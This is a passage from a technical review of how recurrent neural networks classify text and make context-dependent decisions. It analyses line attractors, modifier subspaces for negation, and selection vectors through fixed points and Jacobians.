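| Eigenvalue | Time constant, in words | Share of a word's effect left after 175 words | Average share left at the end, over all 175 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 | almost none | 6% |
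| 0.99 | about 100 | 17% | 47% |
| 0.999 | about 1,000 | 84% | 92% |

The time constant alone does not distinguish decay from growth, because its definition uses an absolute value. An eigenvalue of 1.001 also gives a time constant of about 1,000 words, but it amplifies a word's effect by 19 per cent over a review of this length.

In the Yelp LSTM, the slowest mode has a time constant of about 1,000 words and the next two have time constants of about 100. Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed only the slowest mode and acknowledged that others probably contribute. That contribution could be substantial, because a mode with a time constant of 100 words still holds, on average, almost half of each word's effect when the review ends (last column of the table). Its size depends on how strongly the words drive these modes and how strongly the modes affect the readout, neither of which the paper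 reports.

These modes also weaken the evidence from the runs without input. A displacement that decays with a time constant of 100 words shrinks by only 1 per cent per step, so the state can appear to have stopped after a few steps while it is still some distance from the line.

### Positive and negative words

To test the two predictions about words, Maheswaranathan and colleagues used a bag-of-words classifier to choose 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words. Positive and negative words pushed the LSTM's state in opposite directions. At every slow point, the dot product of this change in state with the selection vector had opposite signs for positive and negative words and was close to zero for neutral words. The right eigenvector of the slowest mode aligned with the curve far more closely than random directions did.

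The alignment of the right eigenvector is weaker evidence than it looks. Let $h^*(\theta)$ be a curve of fixed points, where $\theta$ is the position along it. Every point satisfies $F(h^*(\theta), 0) = h^*(\theta)$, and differentiating both sides with respect to $\theta$ gives

$$J_{\text{rec}}\,\frac{dh^*}{d\theta} = \frac{dh^*}{d\theta}$$

In any network with such a curve, the direction of the curve is therefore a right eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, or approximately so for slow points. The alignment confirms that the 500 points belong to a continuous curve, but it doesn't add evidence that the network uses the curve to classify reviews. The comparison with random directions is also an easy test to pass, because nearly all directions in a space of many dimensions are almost perpendicular to the curve.

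The selection vector's response to sentiment is the best evidence in the study that the line of fixed points is related to the task. A network could have such a line and a selection vector that responds to a word's length or grammatical role instead. Because a bag-of-words classifier supplied the word lists, the result also means that the slow mode sorts these words much as the simpler model does.

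### Running the approximation through a review

Question 1 of the first section is whether the reduced description reproduces the behaviour. Maheswaranathan and colleagues checked this first for single steps. They calculated the next state from each state the LSTM visited, once with the full update rule and once with the linearisation at the nearest slow point. The two results differed by about 10 per cent of the length of the state vector.

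Whether this error is small depends on how far one word moves the state. If a typical word moved the state by a tenth of the state's length, the error would be as large as the movement being predicted. The error divided by the length of the step would be a more relevant measure, but they do not give it. The single-step test also restarts from the true state after every word, so errors cannot accumulate.

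The errors accumulate over many steps, and the trajectories diverge. Maheswaranathan and colleagues report that the linearised LSTM classifies reviews much less accurately than the full network, though they give no figure. They conclude that a single linearisation cannot replace the full network.

A line attractor makes this kind of failure likely. Errors in the fast modes disappear within a few words, but an error along the line persists, just as evidence does. If each word adds an error of size $e$ along the line, 175 errors with the same sign add up to $175e$, and errors with random signs typically reach about $13e$. The poor accuracy is therefore compatible with the hypothesis, but it means that nobody has confirmed the hypothesis by running the reduced system in place of the network, as Sussillo and Barak did, with mixed results, for their moving-average task.

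Maheswaranathan and colleagues also trained a linear model directly on the task, and it was only about 3 per cent worse than the LSTM. They infer that the linearised network fails because of approximation errors, not because linear systems are too limited. That seems right, but the trained linear model has its own weights, so its accuracy shows that linear accumulation can nearly solve the task, not whether the LSTM solves it the same way.

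### A baseline that ignores word order

The test accuracies of all twelve networks, with a bag-of-words baseline, are as follows:

| Model | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% |
| Vanilla | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% |
| UGRNN | 95.67% | 87.96% | 77.74% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% |

The bag-of-words baseline outperforms all four networks on IMDB and the vanilla network on every dataset. Maheswaranathan and colleagues say the gated networks did a few percentage points better than the baseline, but this is true only on Yelp, where they lead by 1.7 to 2.5 points. On the Stanford sentences, the GRU and the LSTM lead by about half a point or less, and the UGRNN trails by two points.

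On IMDB and the Stanford data, then, a network that only added up word scores could be about as accurate as these networks. On Yelp, the GRU makes over a third fewer errors than the baseline, so it probably does more than add up word scores. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspect an unknown mechanism for phrases such as "not bad", which the next section covers. Even where their accuracy is similar, the network and the baseline could misclassify different reviews. Calculating the summed word scores from the Jacobians and comparing them with the network's output on each review would be more informative than comparing accuracy.

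One of the twelve networks doesn't fit the account. The states of the vanilla network trained on Yelp show an unstable oscillation, which the paper describes as another solution to the task. The network's accuracy is only 0.4 points below the baseline. At least two kinds of dynamics can therefore classify these reviews with accuracy in the nineties, and accuracy doesn't show which kind a network has. The other eleven networks fit the account, but each is the best of its kind on validation data, so they cannot show how often training produces other dynamics.

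The study also reports no experiment that removes the line-attractor direction. Removing it at the end of a review would prove little, because the line is aligned with the readout, so the output would be lost whatever the network had used as its memory. One could instead reset the position along the line halfway through a review and let the network process the rest. If the line holds the memory, the output should then depend only on the second half. One could also do the opposite and move the state to the nearest slow point after every word, discarding everything except its position on the line. If the modes with time constants of about 100 words are unimportant, accuracy should hardly change.

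### Whether a line attractor can survive small changes

An exact line attractor requires exact weights, and neuroscientists call this the fine-tuning problem. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, illustrate it with two units that inhibit each other. In continuous time, and with $w$ for the strength of inhibition, the equations are

$$\dot{x}_1 = -x_1 + [1 - w x_2]_+, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -x_2 + [1 - w x_1]_+$$

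where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative values by zero. At $w = 1$, all states with $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ and no negative activity are fixed, so the pair can store any difference between −1 and 1. The eigenvalues are $w - 1$ for the difference and $-w - 1$ for the sum, which makes them 0 and −2.

At $w = 0.99$, a stored difference slowly decays, and the only remaining fixed point has both units equally active. At $w = 1.01$, the difference slowly grows until only one unit is active, so there are two stable points with a saddle between them. Either change destroys the line of fixed points. But over ten units of time, the stored difference changes by only about a tenth, while displacements off the line vanish almost completely.

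Ságodi and colleagues argue that this is the general case. They rely on a theorem by Fenichel about bounded attractors that pull in nearby states much faster than states move along them. After a small enough change to the dynamics, a nearby attracting set with the same topology remains, and states move along it slowly. After time $t$, a stored value has moved on average by at most $t$ times the highest speed on this set. They also prove the converse, that a slow set whose highest speed is $\eta$ can be made an exact attractor by some change to the dynamics no larger than $\eta$.

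They then trained networks of several architectures to remember an angle or to integrate angular velocity. All the solutions had a slow ring. Most rings consisted of stable points alternating with saddles, but some networks had slow cycles instead. Networks that performed equally well over the 256 steps used in training could have very different errors after that. Architecture can make the ring even slower. In *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026), networks in which the pooled activity of the units scales down each unit's response reached maximum speeds of only $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-4}$ on a similar memory task.

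This is a good reply for a sentiment classifier, which has to remember only until the review ends, but it makes the claim less specific. "Line attractor" now covers systems with one, two, or many stable points, and an analysis that accepts every point below a speed threshold does not distinguish between them. The difference would matter only if someone ran the network for far longer than a review.

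The theorem's condition on speeds is harder to meet. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same condition to study whether the slow line in a decision network persists when the inputs change, a question that also applies to a network that reads words. In the Yelp LSTM, the slowest mode lasts about ten times as long as the next two, but those two still take much of a review to decay. Ságodi and colleagues also added noise to the state during training, which they credit with producing a clear separation of speeds, but the sentiment study mentions no such noise.

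Gates also reduce the precision needed for a long time constant. In a GRU, a unit's next value is $z$ times its old value plus $1 - z$ times a newly computed one, where the gate $z$ lies between 0 and 1. If the new value is roughly $g$ times the old one, the eigenvalue is $z + (1 - z)g$. Without a gate ($z = 0$), a time constant of 1,000 steps requires $g = 0.999$, and $g = 0.8$ gives only 4.5 steps. With $z = 0.99$, $g = 0.9$ is enough for 1,000 steps, and $g = 0.8$ still gives 500.

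*Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs* (Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab, 2020) shows that, in large networks with random weights, the update gate of a GRU and the forget gate of an LSTM can make many eigenvalues accumulate near 1. *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab, 2020) shows that gates allow a related continuous-time model to integrate its inputs over a wide range of parameters, though this result is exact only for gates that act as perfect switches.

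These results make line attractors in gated networks less surprising. If random weights already produce slow modes, then finding slow modes in a trained GRU or LSTM is weak evidence of what the network learned. The link between the selection vector and the sentiment of words is stronger evidence, because random weights would not produce it. The theory may also help explain why the exception was a vanilla network, which has no gates, but one network is too few to tell.

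### More than two classes

A classifier with $N$ classes computes a score for each and chooses the highest. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which is highest, so a network that accumulates evidence for all classes needs to store only $N - 1$ numbers. For two classes this is one number, which position along a line can represent. Aitken and colleagues extended the sentiment result in 2021. According to *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, they found that the attractors of a text classifier with $N$ categories form an $(N - 1)$-dimensional simplex, which is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four. The structure of the dataset determines the exact shape.

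The same 2024 paper tests this on intent detection, in which a network recognises what a user wants from a short request such as "Play twenties on Groove Shark". The SNIPS dataset has seven intents in nearly equal numbers, so the attractors should fill six dimensions. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026) extends the study and measures dimension as the number of principal components that account for 95 per cent of the variance in the states. This number varied with the architecture and layer sizes and was often below six. With 20 hidden units and 10 embedding units, it was four for the GRU and the vanilla network and five for the LSTM.

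This measure describes the states the network visits, but the prediction is about the attractors, so the measure does not settle whether the simplex is there. In the sentiment networks, the states needed two or three components although the slow points formed a single curve. A network can also choose among seven classes using fewer than six dimensions. Seven readout vectors that point to the corners of a heptagon lie in a plane, and each gives the highest score for states in its own direction. Such a network can classify correctly without keeping separate totals for all seven intents.

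The fixed points are a more direct test. A search from more than 25,000 visited states, with the same threshold of $10^{-8}$, found only a few isolated points:

| Network | Embedding and hidden units | Stable points | Saddles with one unstable direction | Other saddles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 10 and 10 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Vanilla | 16 and 16 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU | 10 and 10 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU | 16 and 16 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

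A continuous simplex would have produced many slow points, as the line did in the sentiment networks. The number of fixed points should be odd, as in the flip-flop network, but the list for the smaller GRU has twelve. Either the search missed at least one, or some of the twelve are only slow points.

All four networks have fewer stable points than intents, so they cannot separate the seven intents by settling into a different attractor for each. The final states still form seven clear clusters, each aligned with the readout vector for its intent. This is likely because requests are only a handful of words long, so the network may classify them well before its state has settled. In that case, the attractors would matter less than the path towards them. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* leaves the role of the fixed points and their basins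 to future work.

Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues also trained a GRU on ATIS, a set of questions about air travel in which almost three quarters of the examples have the intent "flight". They analysed the 16 intents that occur in both the training and the test data. The network was 93.7 per cent accurate. Nine components accounted for 95 per cent of the variance. The common intents formed separate clusters, while most of the rare ones merged into one dense region. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, the network scored 0.97 for "flight" and 0 for "meal", which had six training examples.

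Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues regard the merged clusters as a mechanistic explanation of these failures. To some extent the clusters restate the failures, since a linear readout cannot separate states that lie on top of each other. Their distinction between the separation of the clusters and the alignment of the readout is more useful because it gives a testable prediction. Retraining the readout alone should restore the correct answers where the clusters are separate but the readout points the wrong way, but not where the clusters have merged.

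## How the same classifiers handle negation and emphasis

If a network only adds up word scores along a line attractor, it scores "not bad" as the score of "not" plus the score of "bad", regardless of word order. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, who also co-wrote the 2019 sentiment study, tested this by shuffling the words of each test review. The accuracy of their best Yelp network, a GRU, fell by about 4 percentage points. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), they look for the part of the computation that the line attractor leaves out.

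The GRU's 4-point drop in accuracy when the words are shuffled probably overstates how much word order helps. On intact reviews, the GRU's accuracy is 95.84 per cent, only 2.3 points above the 93.57 per cent of a bag-of-words model, which ignores order. On shuffled reviews, the GRU gets about 92 per cent, which is worse than the bag-of-words model, probably because shuffling also creates phrases nobody wrote. For example, it can put "not" in front of "delicious", and a network that handles negation will then negate the wrong word.

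### Why a linear description cannot negate

Near a slow point, a word $x$ changes the state by $J_{\text{inp}}x$, where $J_{\text{inp}}$ is the input Jacobian, whatever the network has just read. For "not" to reverse "bad", the input Jacobian has to be different in the state the network is in after reading "not".

A system of two numbers is enough to show how this can work. Let $s$ be the position along a line and $m$ the displacement off it:

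$$s(t+1) = s(t) + (1 + m(t))\,v(t), \qquad m(t+1) = 0.5\,m(t) + u(t)$$

Here $v$ is the current word's valence (its positive or negative sentiment), and $u$ is a push that only modifiers such as "not" provide. "Bad" has $v = -1$ and $u = 0$, while "not" has $v = 0$ and $u = -2$. On its own, "bad" lowers $s$ by 1. Right after "not", $m$ is −2 and the factor $1 + m$ is −1, so "bad" raises $s$ by 1. The displacement then halves with every neutral word in between:

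| Neutral words between "not" and "bad" | $m$ when "bad" arrives | Effect of "bad" on $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | +1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.25 | −0.75 |

Without input, every state with $m = 0$ is fixed, so the system has a line attractor. Linearising on that line removes the product $m\,v$, which is a second-order term, and the first equation becomes $s(t+1) = s(t) + v(t)$. The linear description still contains $m$ as a mode that halves at each step, but this mode has no effect on $s$. "Not" therefore gets a score of zero, and an analyst would take it for a neutral word.

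Maheswaranathan and Sussillo therefore linearise somewhere else. They write $h^{\text{mod}}$ for the state right after a modifier and approximate the next step as

$$h_t \approx F(h^{\text{mod}}, 0) + J_{\text{inp}}(h^{\text{mod}})\,x_t$$

$h^{\text{mod}}$ can be any state, fixed point or not, because it is used to approximate the effect of a single word. Fixed points matter when the same approximation is applied many times in a row, because away from them the state soon leaves the region where the approximation holds.

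### A toy language with two modifiers

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo made up a small language to test whether trained networks do anything of this kind. Its ordinary words have valences of −2 ("awful"), −1 ("bad"), 0 ("the"), 1 ("good") and 2 ("awesome"). Its two modifiers are "extremely", which doubles the valence of the next word, and "not", which flips the sign of the next four words. They generated random 50-word reviews and trained networks to output the running total of the valences after each word. For example, "not the the good" lowers the total by 1.

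A GRU trained on this language has a line attractor that stores the total. Both modifiers push the state off the line, and the state stays off for as long as the modifier should act, which is one step for "extremely" and four for "not". Linearising in the input at $h^{\text{mod}}$ works well. The output it predicts for the next word is on average about 92 per cent of the full update rule's output.

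The fixed points still explain part of how modifiers work. On the line near the displaced states, the recurrent Jacobian has three eigenvalues well apart from the bulk of the fast modes. One belongs to a mode that decays almost at once, and the other two belong to an oscillating pair. "Extremely" moves the state mainly in the fast mode, and "not" moves it mainly in the pair. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the fast mode's component from the state after "extremely", the modifier no longer affected "bad". Removing the pair's component after "not" also eliminated that modifier's effect, even with three neutral words between "not" and "bad". The recurrent Jacobian on the line therefore shows how long a modifier's effect lasts, but identifying the effect itself requires the input Jacobian off the line.

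### Modifiers in real reviews

In the toy language, the modifiers are known in advance. To find them in Yelp reviews, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo fed the GRU each of the 10,000 most common words separately, starting from the same point on the line attractor each time. They measured how much each word changed the input Jacobian by taking the square root of the sum of squared changes in all its entries. Most words changed the Jacobian very little and a few changed it a lot. These few included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also "zero", "two", "poisoning" and "worst". The cut-off for counting a word as a modifier was arbitrary, though they report that the results don't depend much on it.

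This measure gives the size of a change but not its direction. For the direction, they took the 100 most positive and 100 most negative words of a bag-of-words model and calculated how much a preceding modifier changes each word's effect on the output:

$$w \cdot \left[J_{\text{inp}}(h^{\text{mod}}) - J_{\text{inp}}(h^*)\right] x$$

After "the", the changes are close to zero. "Extremely" makes positive words more positive and negative words more negative, and "not" does the reverse. Because the formula uses the readout weights $w$, it measures the change in the output one step later. The classification depends on the effect that remains when the review ends, so the selection vector would be a better choice than $w$. The two can differ considerably in this network, where a word's immediate effect on the output is much larger than its lasting one.

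"Not" and "extremely" each displace the network's state for about 5 to 10 words. To describe all the modifiers together, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo ran a principal component analysis on the states they lead to and made the resulting directions perpendicular to the line attractor. They call the space spanned by these directions the modifier subspace. Two components account for 96.2 per cent of the variance. Negators lie on one side of the subspace and intensifiers on the other. Displacements decay with a mean time constant of 2.6 words along the first component and 4.3 words along the second, so 21 and 39 per cent remain after four words, and 2 and 10 per cent after ten. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo describe the scope of modifiers as "tens of tokens", but these figures suggest ten words or fewer for an average modifier.

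Some modifiers, such as "zero" and "five", use only the faster component. "Stars" is the word whose effect depends strongly on that component. This makes sense for phrases such as "zero stars", where the modifier has to act on the next word and little else.

The usual plot of the network's states, on their first two principal components, shows the line attractor clearly but not the modifier displacements. Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, and a displacement that occurs only after certain words and lasts a few steps contributes little variance. Discarding the low-variance directions as noise would therefore remove the mechanism for negation from the analysis.

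The displacements may also explain part of the poor accuracy of the linearised LSTM in the previous section. That approximation uses the Jacobians at the nearest slow point, which is still on the line after "not", so the linearised network processes "bad" as if "not" had not occurred. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* replaces the nearest-point rule with a second network, which is trained together with the first and computes a linearisation point from the current state. In principle, this point could be different after "not". However, the training also penalises points that are not nearly fixed, and the slow points found in the sentiment networks all lie on the line. The paper tests the method on a 3-bit memory, a context-dependent integration task and recordings from a monkey, so it is unclear how well it would work on text.

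### Removing the modifier subspace

The toy GRU could not modify words once the relevant modes were removed. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo ran a similar test on the Yelp GRU. After every word, they removed the part of the state that lay in the modifier subspace, this time using three components. They first tried this on "This movie is awesome. I like it." and on versions of it with negation and with intensifiers. The network's output became nearly the same for all three, and its output for the plain version changed little. Over the whole test set, accuracy fell by about 4 points, equivalent to the drop from shuffling. Removing a random three-dimensional subspace had a negligible effect.

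This is much better evidence than the 2019 study had for the line attractor, because nobody tested the line attractor by removing it. But the random control is weak. The GRU has roughly 200 dimensions or more, so three random directions account for, on average, only about 1.5 per cent of the squared length of any displacement. Removing so little should do no harm, whatever the network is computing. A fairer control would remove three directions that carry as much activity as the modifier subspace but are perpendicular to both it and the line.

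The size of the loss also needs explaining. A GRU that has lost its modifiers but still adds up word scores should perform about as well as a bag-of-words model, yet it scores about 2 points lower. Perhaps its word scores work well only in combination with the modifiers, since training adjusted the two together. Or perhaps the subspace has other functions too. Shuffling the words within each review after removing the subspace would test whether only a plain sum remains. If so, accuracy should not fall any further.

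The vanilla network has no clear modifier subspace. The word "not" hardly changes its response to "awesome" or "awful", and shuffling the words does not reduce its accuracy. The LSTM and the UGRNN respond to modifiers much as the GRU does, and the LSTM has a similar modifier subspace. Vanilla networks could in theory implement the same mechanism, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect that they are hard to train to do it.

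Other classification tasks may not require processing modifiers this way. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) found that a word such as "football" moves a news classifier's state by roughly the same amount wherever the state is on the plane of slow points. They conclude that word order has little influence on the prediction. This is plausible for news topics, but the finding does not establish it. A modifier acts by moving the state off the attractor, so a word's effect could be uniform across the plane but very different away from it. Shuffling the words in each article would test the conclusion more directly.

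### First words and last words

The GRU also uses the modifier subspace at the start of each review. Its initial state, which is learned in training, lies far from the line attractor, displaced in much the same way as after "extremely", although one would expect it to lie at a neutral position on the line. The first few words of a review therefore count for more than they would in the middle.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the two-dimensional modifier subspace from the starting state only. Accuracy fell by 0.17 points on the test set (68 reviews) and 0.23 points on the training set (1,150 reviews). Removing a random two-dimensional subspace had no effect.

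The last words of a review also count for more, but for a different reason. A word such as "awesome" affects the output strongly at first, and its effect shrinks over about 50 words to a smaller lasting value. When the review ends, the most recent words still have some of this extra initial effect. Two modes, with time constants of about 20 and 7 words, produce most of it. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added 50 blank tokens to the end of every review to let the extra effect decay, accuracy fell by 0.05 points on the test set (20 reviews) and 0.2 points on the training set (1,000 reviews).

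The test-set figure could be due to chance. If the padding changed the answers to 400 reviews at random, the net change would typically be about 20. The training-set figure is harder to attribute to chance. It is also more relevant, since the hypothesis is that the network learned the effect because it helped during training.

Fixed-point analysis can explain why the classifiers give extra weight to the last words of a text, but not why they give extra weight to the first. The linear formula in the previous section gives late words more weight once it includes the faster modes, because the contributions of earlier words have had more time to decay. For example, a mode with a time constant of 20 words retains 60 per cent of a word's contribution ten words later. The extra weight on early words, like negation, depends on the input Jacobian being different away from the line attractor.

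### A word-count model with modifiers added

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo summarise the effect of modifiers in a single equation:

$$J_{\text{inp}}(h^{\text{mod}}) = J_{\text{inp}}(h^*) + \sum_{p=1}^{P} \left[(h^{\text{mod}} - h^*) \cdot m_p\right] A_p$$

Each $m_p$ is a direction in the state space, and each $A_p$ is a matrix of the same size as the input Jacobian. The further the state is displaced along $m_p$, the more of $A_p$ is added. The model is called bilinear because multiplying the Jacobian by a word gives a product of state and input, like $m\,v$ in the two-number system. With one, two and three terms, it captures 83, 96 and 98 per cent of the variation in the input Jacobian across the modifier words. The terms were fitted to these same words, so the percentages show how compact the summary is, not how well it would predict the effect of a new modifier.

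They then built the idea into a bag-of-words classifier. In simplified form, its output is

$$b + \sum_t \left[\beta(x_t) + c_t\,\beta_{\text{mod}}(x_t)\right]$$

Every word has an ordinary weight $\beta$ and an extra weight $\beta_{\text{mod}}$, which is multiplied by the current strength of modification, $c_t$. This strength is the sum of the contributions from earlier modifiers. Each of the 400 modifiers has its own $\alpha$ and $\tau$, and contributes $\alpha e^{-k/\tau}$ after $k$ words. The study uses three sets of extra weights, but its published formula multiplies all three by the same strength, which makes them equivalent to one set. The start and end of a review can also act as modifiers. In the simpler versions, modifiers only scale the ordinary weights.

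| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% | 89.47% |
| With start and end, scaling only | 93.99% | 89.57% |
| With start and end, extra weights | 94.37% | 89.60% |
| With modifiers, scaling only | 94.76% | 89.90% |
| With modifiers, extra weights | 95.40% | 90.68% |
| With modifiers, start and end, extra weights | 95.63% | 90.75% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 91.59% |
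| UGRNN | 95.67% | 89.43% |
| Vanilla | 92.96% | 89.55% |

On Yelp, the full model closes 91 per cent of the gap between the bag-of-words model and the GRU. This is good evidence that word scores, short-lived modifiers and some emphasis on the beginning and end of a review are enough to classify Yelp reviews about as well as the GRU does. The extra weights also matter, because "not" does not multiply every word's score by the same number. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo note that linguists had found that negation is closer to addition than to multiplication.

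The rebuilt model's accuracy does not show that the GRU classifies reviews in this way, just as the linear model's accuracy did not in the 2019 study. Its form comes from the analysis of the GRU, but it too learned its own weights from the labelled reviews. On IMDB, the rebuilt model beats the GRU by 1.1 points, so it must be doing something that the IMDB GRU does not do, or does less well. Compared with the LSTM, the best network on IMDB, it makes up only 60 per cent of the gap. Networks with very different dynamics can also reach high accuracy. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a network that adds up evidence according to context without moving along slow or fixed points.

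The study compares the two models' accuracies but does not report how often they agree on individual reviews. On Yelp, the GRU is wrong on 4.16 per cent of the test reviews and the rebuilt model on 4.37 per cent. With these error rates, they could disagree on anywhere from 0.2 per cent of the test set, if the rebuilt model also fails on every review the GRU gets wrong, to 8.5 per cent, or about 3,400 of some 40,000 reviews, if they never fail on the same review.

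Adding emphasis on the first and last words to a simpler model that already has modifiers raises its Yelp accuracy by 0.23 points. In the GRU, removing the emphasis on first words lowers accuracy by 0.17 points and removing the emphasis on last words lowers it by 0.05, a total of 0.22. This agreement is encouraging, but it may be partly luck, because the simpler model could adjust its other weights during training and the perturbed GRU could not.

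A closer test would extend the one suggested in the previous section by taking both the ordinary and the extra weights from the GRU's Jacobians, and the time constants from the measured decay of its displacements. Another test would use inputs on which the rebuilt model and the GRU should differ, such as phrases with two modifiers. The rebuilt model adds the strengths of successive modifiers. If "extremely" adds 1 to a word's factor and "not" subtracts 2, then "not extremely good" has $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$ times the effect of "good". In the toy language, where modifiers multiply, the correct factor is −2, and a GRU trained on that language had to learn such combinations. The Yelp GRU's response to phrases like "not very good" would show whether it adds modifiers or combines them in some other way.

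## Choosing which evidence to add up: one attractor picture, three mechanisms

In the sentiment classifiers, "not" changes how the network processes the next few words. In some tasks, a similar change has to last for a whole trial. Neuroscientists study this with a context-dependent decision task, in which the subject receives two streams of noisy evidence at once and has to add up the one indicated by a cue while ignoring the other. After a later cue, the subject may have to add up the other stream instead.

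Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) gave the best-known account of how a recurrent network can do this, in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*. They recorded neural activity in monkeys performing the task, trained a network on a version of it, and used the network's fixed points to propose a mechanism for both the monkeys and the network.

### Two monkeys and a field of dots

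Two macaques, A and F, watched coloured moving dots for three quarters of a second. Depending on the cue, they had to report the main direction of motion (left or right) or the main colour (red or green) by looking at one of two targets. Motion and colour varied independently, so the same dots could require opposite answers in the two contexts. Both monkeys mostly based their choices on the relevant feature.

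Mante and colleagues recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 signals that each combined the activity of several neurons, in and around the frontal eye field, a part of prefrontal cortex involved in eye movements. Most neurons responded to a mixture of motion, colour, context and the upcoming choice. Mante and colleagues therefore used regression to find one direction in the population's state space for each of these four variables.

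While a monkey watched the dots, the state moved gradually along the choice axis. The evidence also moved it along the motion and colour axes, and in monkey A the irrelevant feature did so almost as strongly as the relevant one. Strong irrelevant motion moved the state further along the motion axis than medium relevant motion did, but had almost no effect on the monkey's choices. The axes pointed in much the same directions in both contexts.

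On this evidence, Mante and colleagues rejected three simple explanations: that the brain blocks the irrelevant feature before it reaches prefrontal cortex, that it changes the direction in which a feature pushes the state so that only relevant evidence pushes along the choice axis, and that it turns the choice axis. However, in monkey F the colour signal looked so much like the choice signal that they could neither accept nor reject early blocking for colour. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, also found that prefrontal activity carries both relevant and irrelevant sensory information.

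### A selection vector that turns

The trained network received the two streams of evidence and a context cue, and had to output +1 or −1 at the end of each trial. The cue was an additional input and did not change the strength of the evidence entering the network.

Mante and colleagues searched for fixed points with the evidence off and the cue on. Each context has its own set of points, which form an approximate line attractor with a stable point at each end, one for each possible answer. As evidence accumulates, the network's state moves along the line.

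A line attractor explains how the network stores evidence, but not how it ignores the irrelevant input. A brief motion pulse at first moves the state about equally far along the line in both contexts. In the motion context, the state then relaxes further in the same direction, while in the colour context it relaxes back to where it started. The two-unit network in the first section similarly stored a pulse of $(0, 1)$ in full but lost a pulse of $(1, -1)$, which is perpendicular to its selection vector. In Mante and colleagues' network, the selection vector changes direction with the context. At every point on the line, it aligns with the relevant input and is perpendicular to the irrelevant one.

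The weights are the same in both contexts, but the cue changes how strongly units respond to small changes in their input. This response depends on the slope of a unit's S-shaped function, which for tanh is 1 at zero and only about 0.18 at 1.5. The cue adds a constant to each unit's input, which moves the units to different parts of the curve. The recurrent Jacobian combines the weights with these slopes, so its eigenvectors can change even though the weights don't.

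The linear approximation closely reproduced the network's response to one-millisecond pulses when the network started from a fixed point. The network's trajectories also resembled the monkeys', except that the monkeys' motion and colour signals clearly faded before the dots disappeared, while the network's lasted until the input stopped. Mante and colleagues suggest that the input to prefrontal cortex weakens once the monkey has decided.

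### Three ways to ignore an input

Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) show in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* that other mechanisms can produce similar trajectories, so the resemblance is not good evidence for a turning selection vector. Mante and Sussillo, two of the people who proposed the 2013 account, are co-authors, so the paper is partly a revision of their own work.

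Suppose that a network has a line attractor in each context and that the two lines are parallel. Write $s$ for the selection vector, scaled so that its dot product with the line's direction is 1, and $i$ for the immediate effect of an evidence pulse on the state ($J_{\text{inp}}x$ in earlier sections). The lasting effect of the pulse is then $s \cdot i$. With subscript 1 for the context where the feature is relevant and 2 for the other, the network has to make $s_1 \cdot i_1$ larger than $s_2 \cdot i_2$. The difference between them is

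$$s_1 \cdot i_1 - s_2 \cdot i_2 = \bar{s} \cdot \Delta i + \Delta s \cdot \bar{i}$$

Here $\Delta$ means the value in context 1 minus the value in context 2, and a bar means the average of the two. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives the left, because the cross terms $s_1 \cdot i_2$ and $s_2 \cdot i_1$ cancel. One can also split $\Delta i$ into a part parallel to the line and a part perpendicular to it:

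$$\bar{s} \cdot \Delta i + \Delta s \cdot \bar{i} = \underbrace{\bar{s} \cdot \Delta i_\parallel}_{\text{direct input change}} + \underbrace{\bar{s} \cdot \Delta i_\perp}_{\text{indirect input change}} + \underbrace{\Delta s \cdot \bar{i}}_{\text{selection change}}$$

Two units are enough to show each mechanism on its own. Let the line run along $(1, 0)$, so that the first unit holds the stored value. The recurrent Jacobian from the first section has the selection vector $(1, 1)$. Without the connection from the second unit to the first, the selection vector is $(1, 0)$. The last column gives the first unit's value when the pulse is relevant minus its value when the pulse is irrelevant, from the moment the pulse has changed the state:

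| Mechanism | $s$, relevant | $s$, irrelevant | $i$, relevant | $i$, irrelevant | Difference after 0, 1, 2, 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection change | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 |
| Direct input change | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Indirect input change | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 |

In every row, $s \cdot i$ is 1 when the feature is relevant and 0 when it isn't, and the fixed points are all the states $(a, 0)$. A list of fixed points therefore cannot reveal which mechanism the network uses, but the eigenvectors and the input Jacobian can. Both come from the same linearisation.

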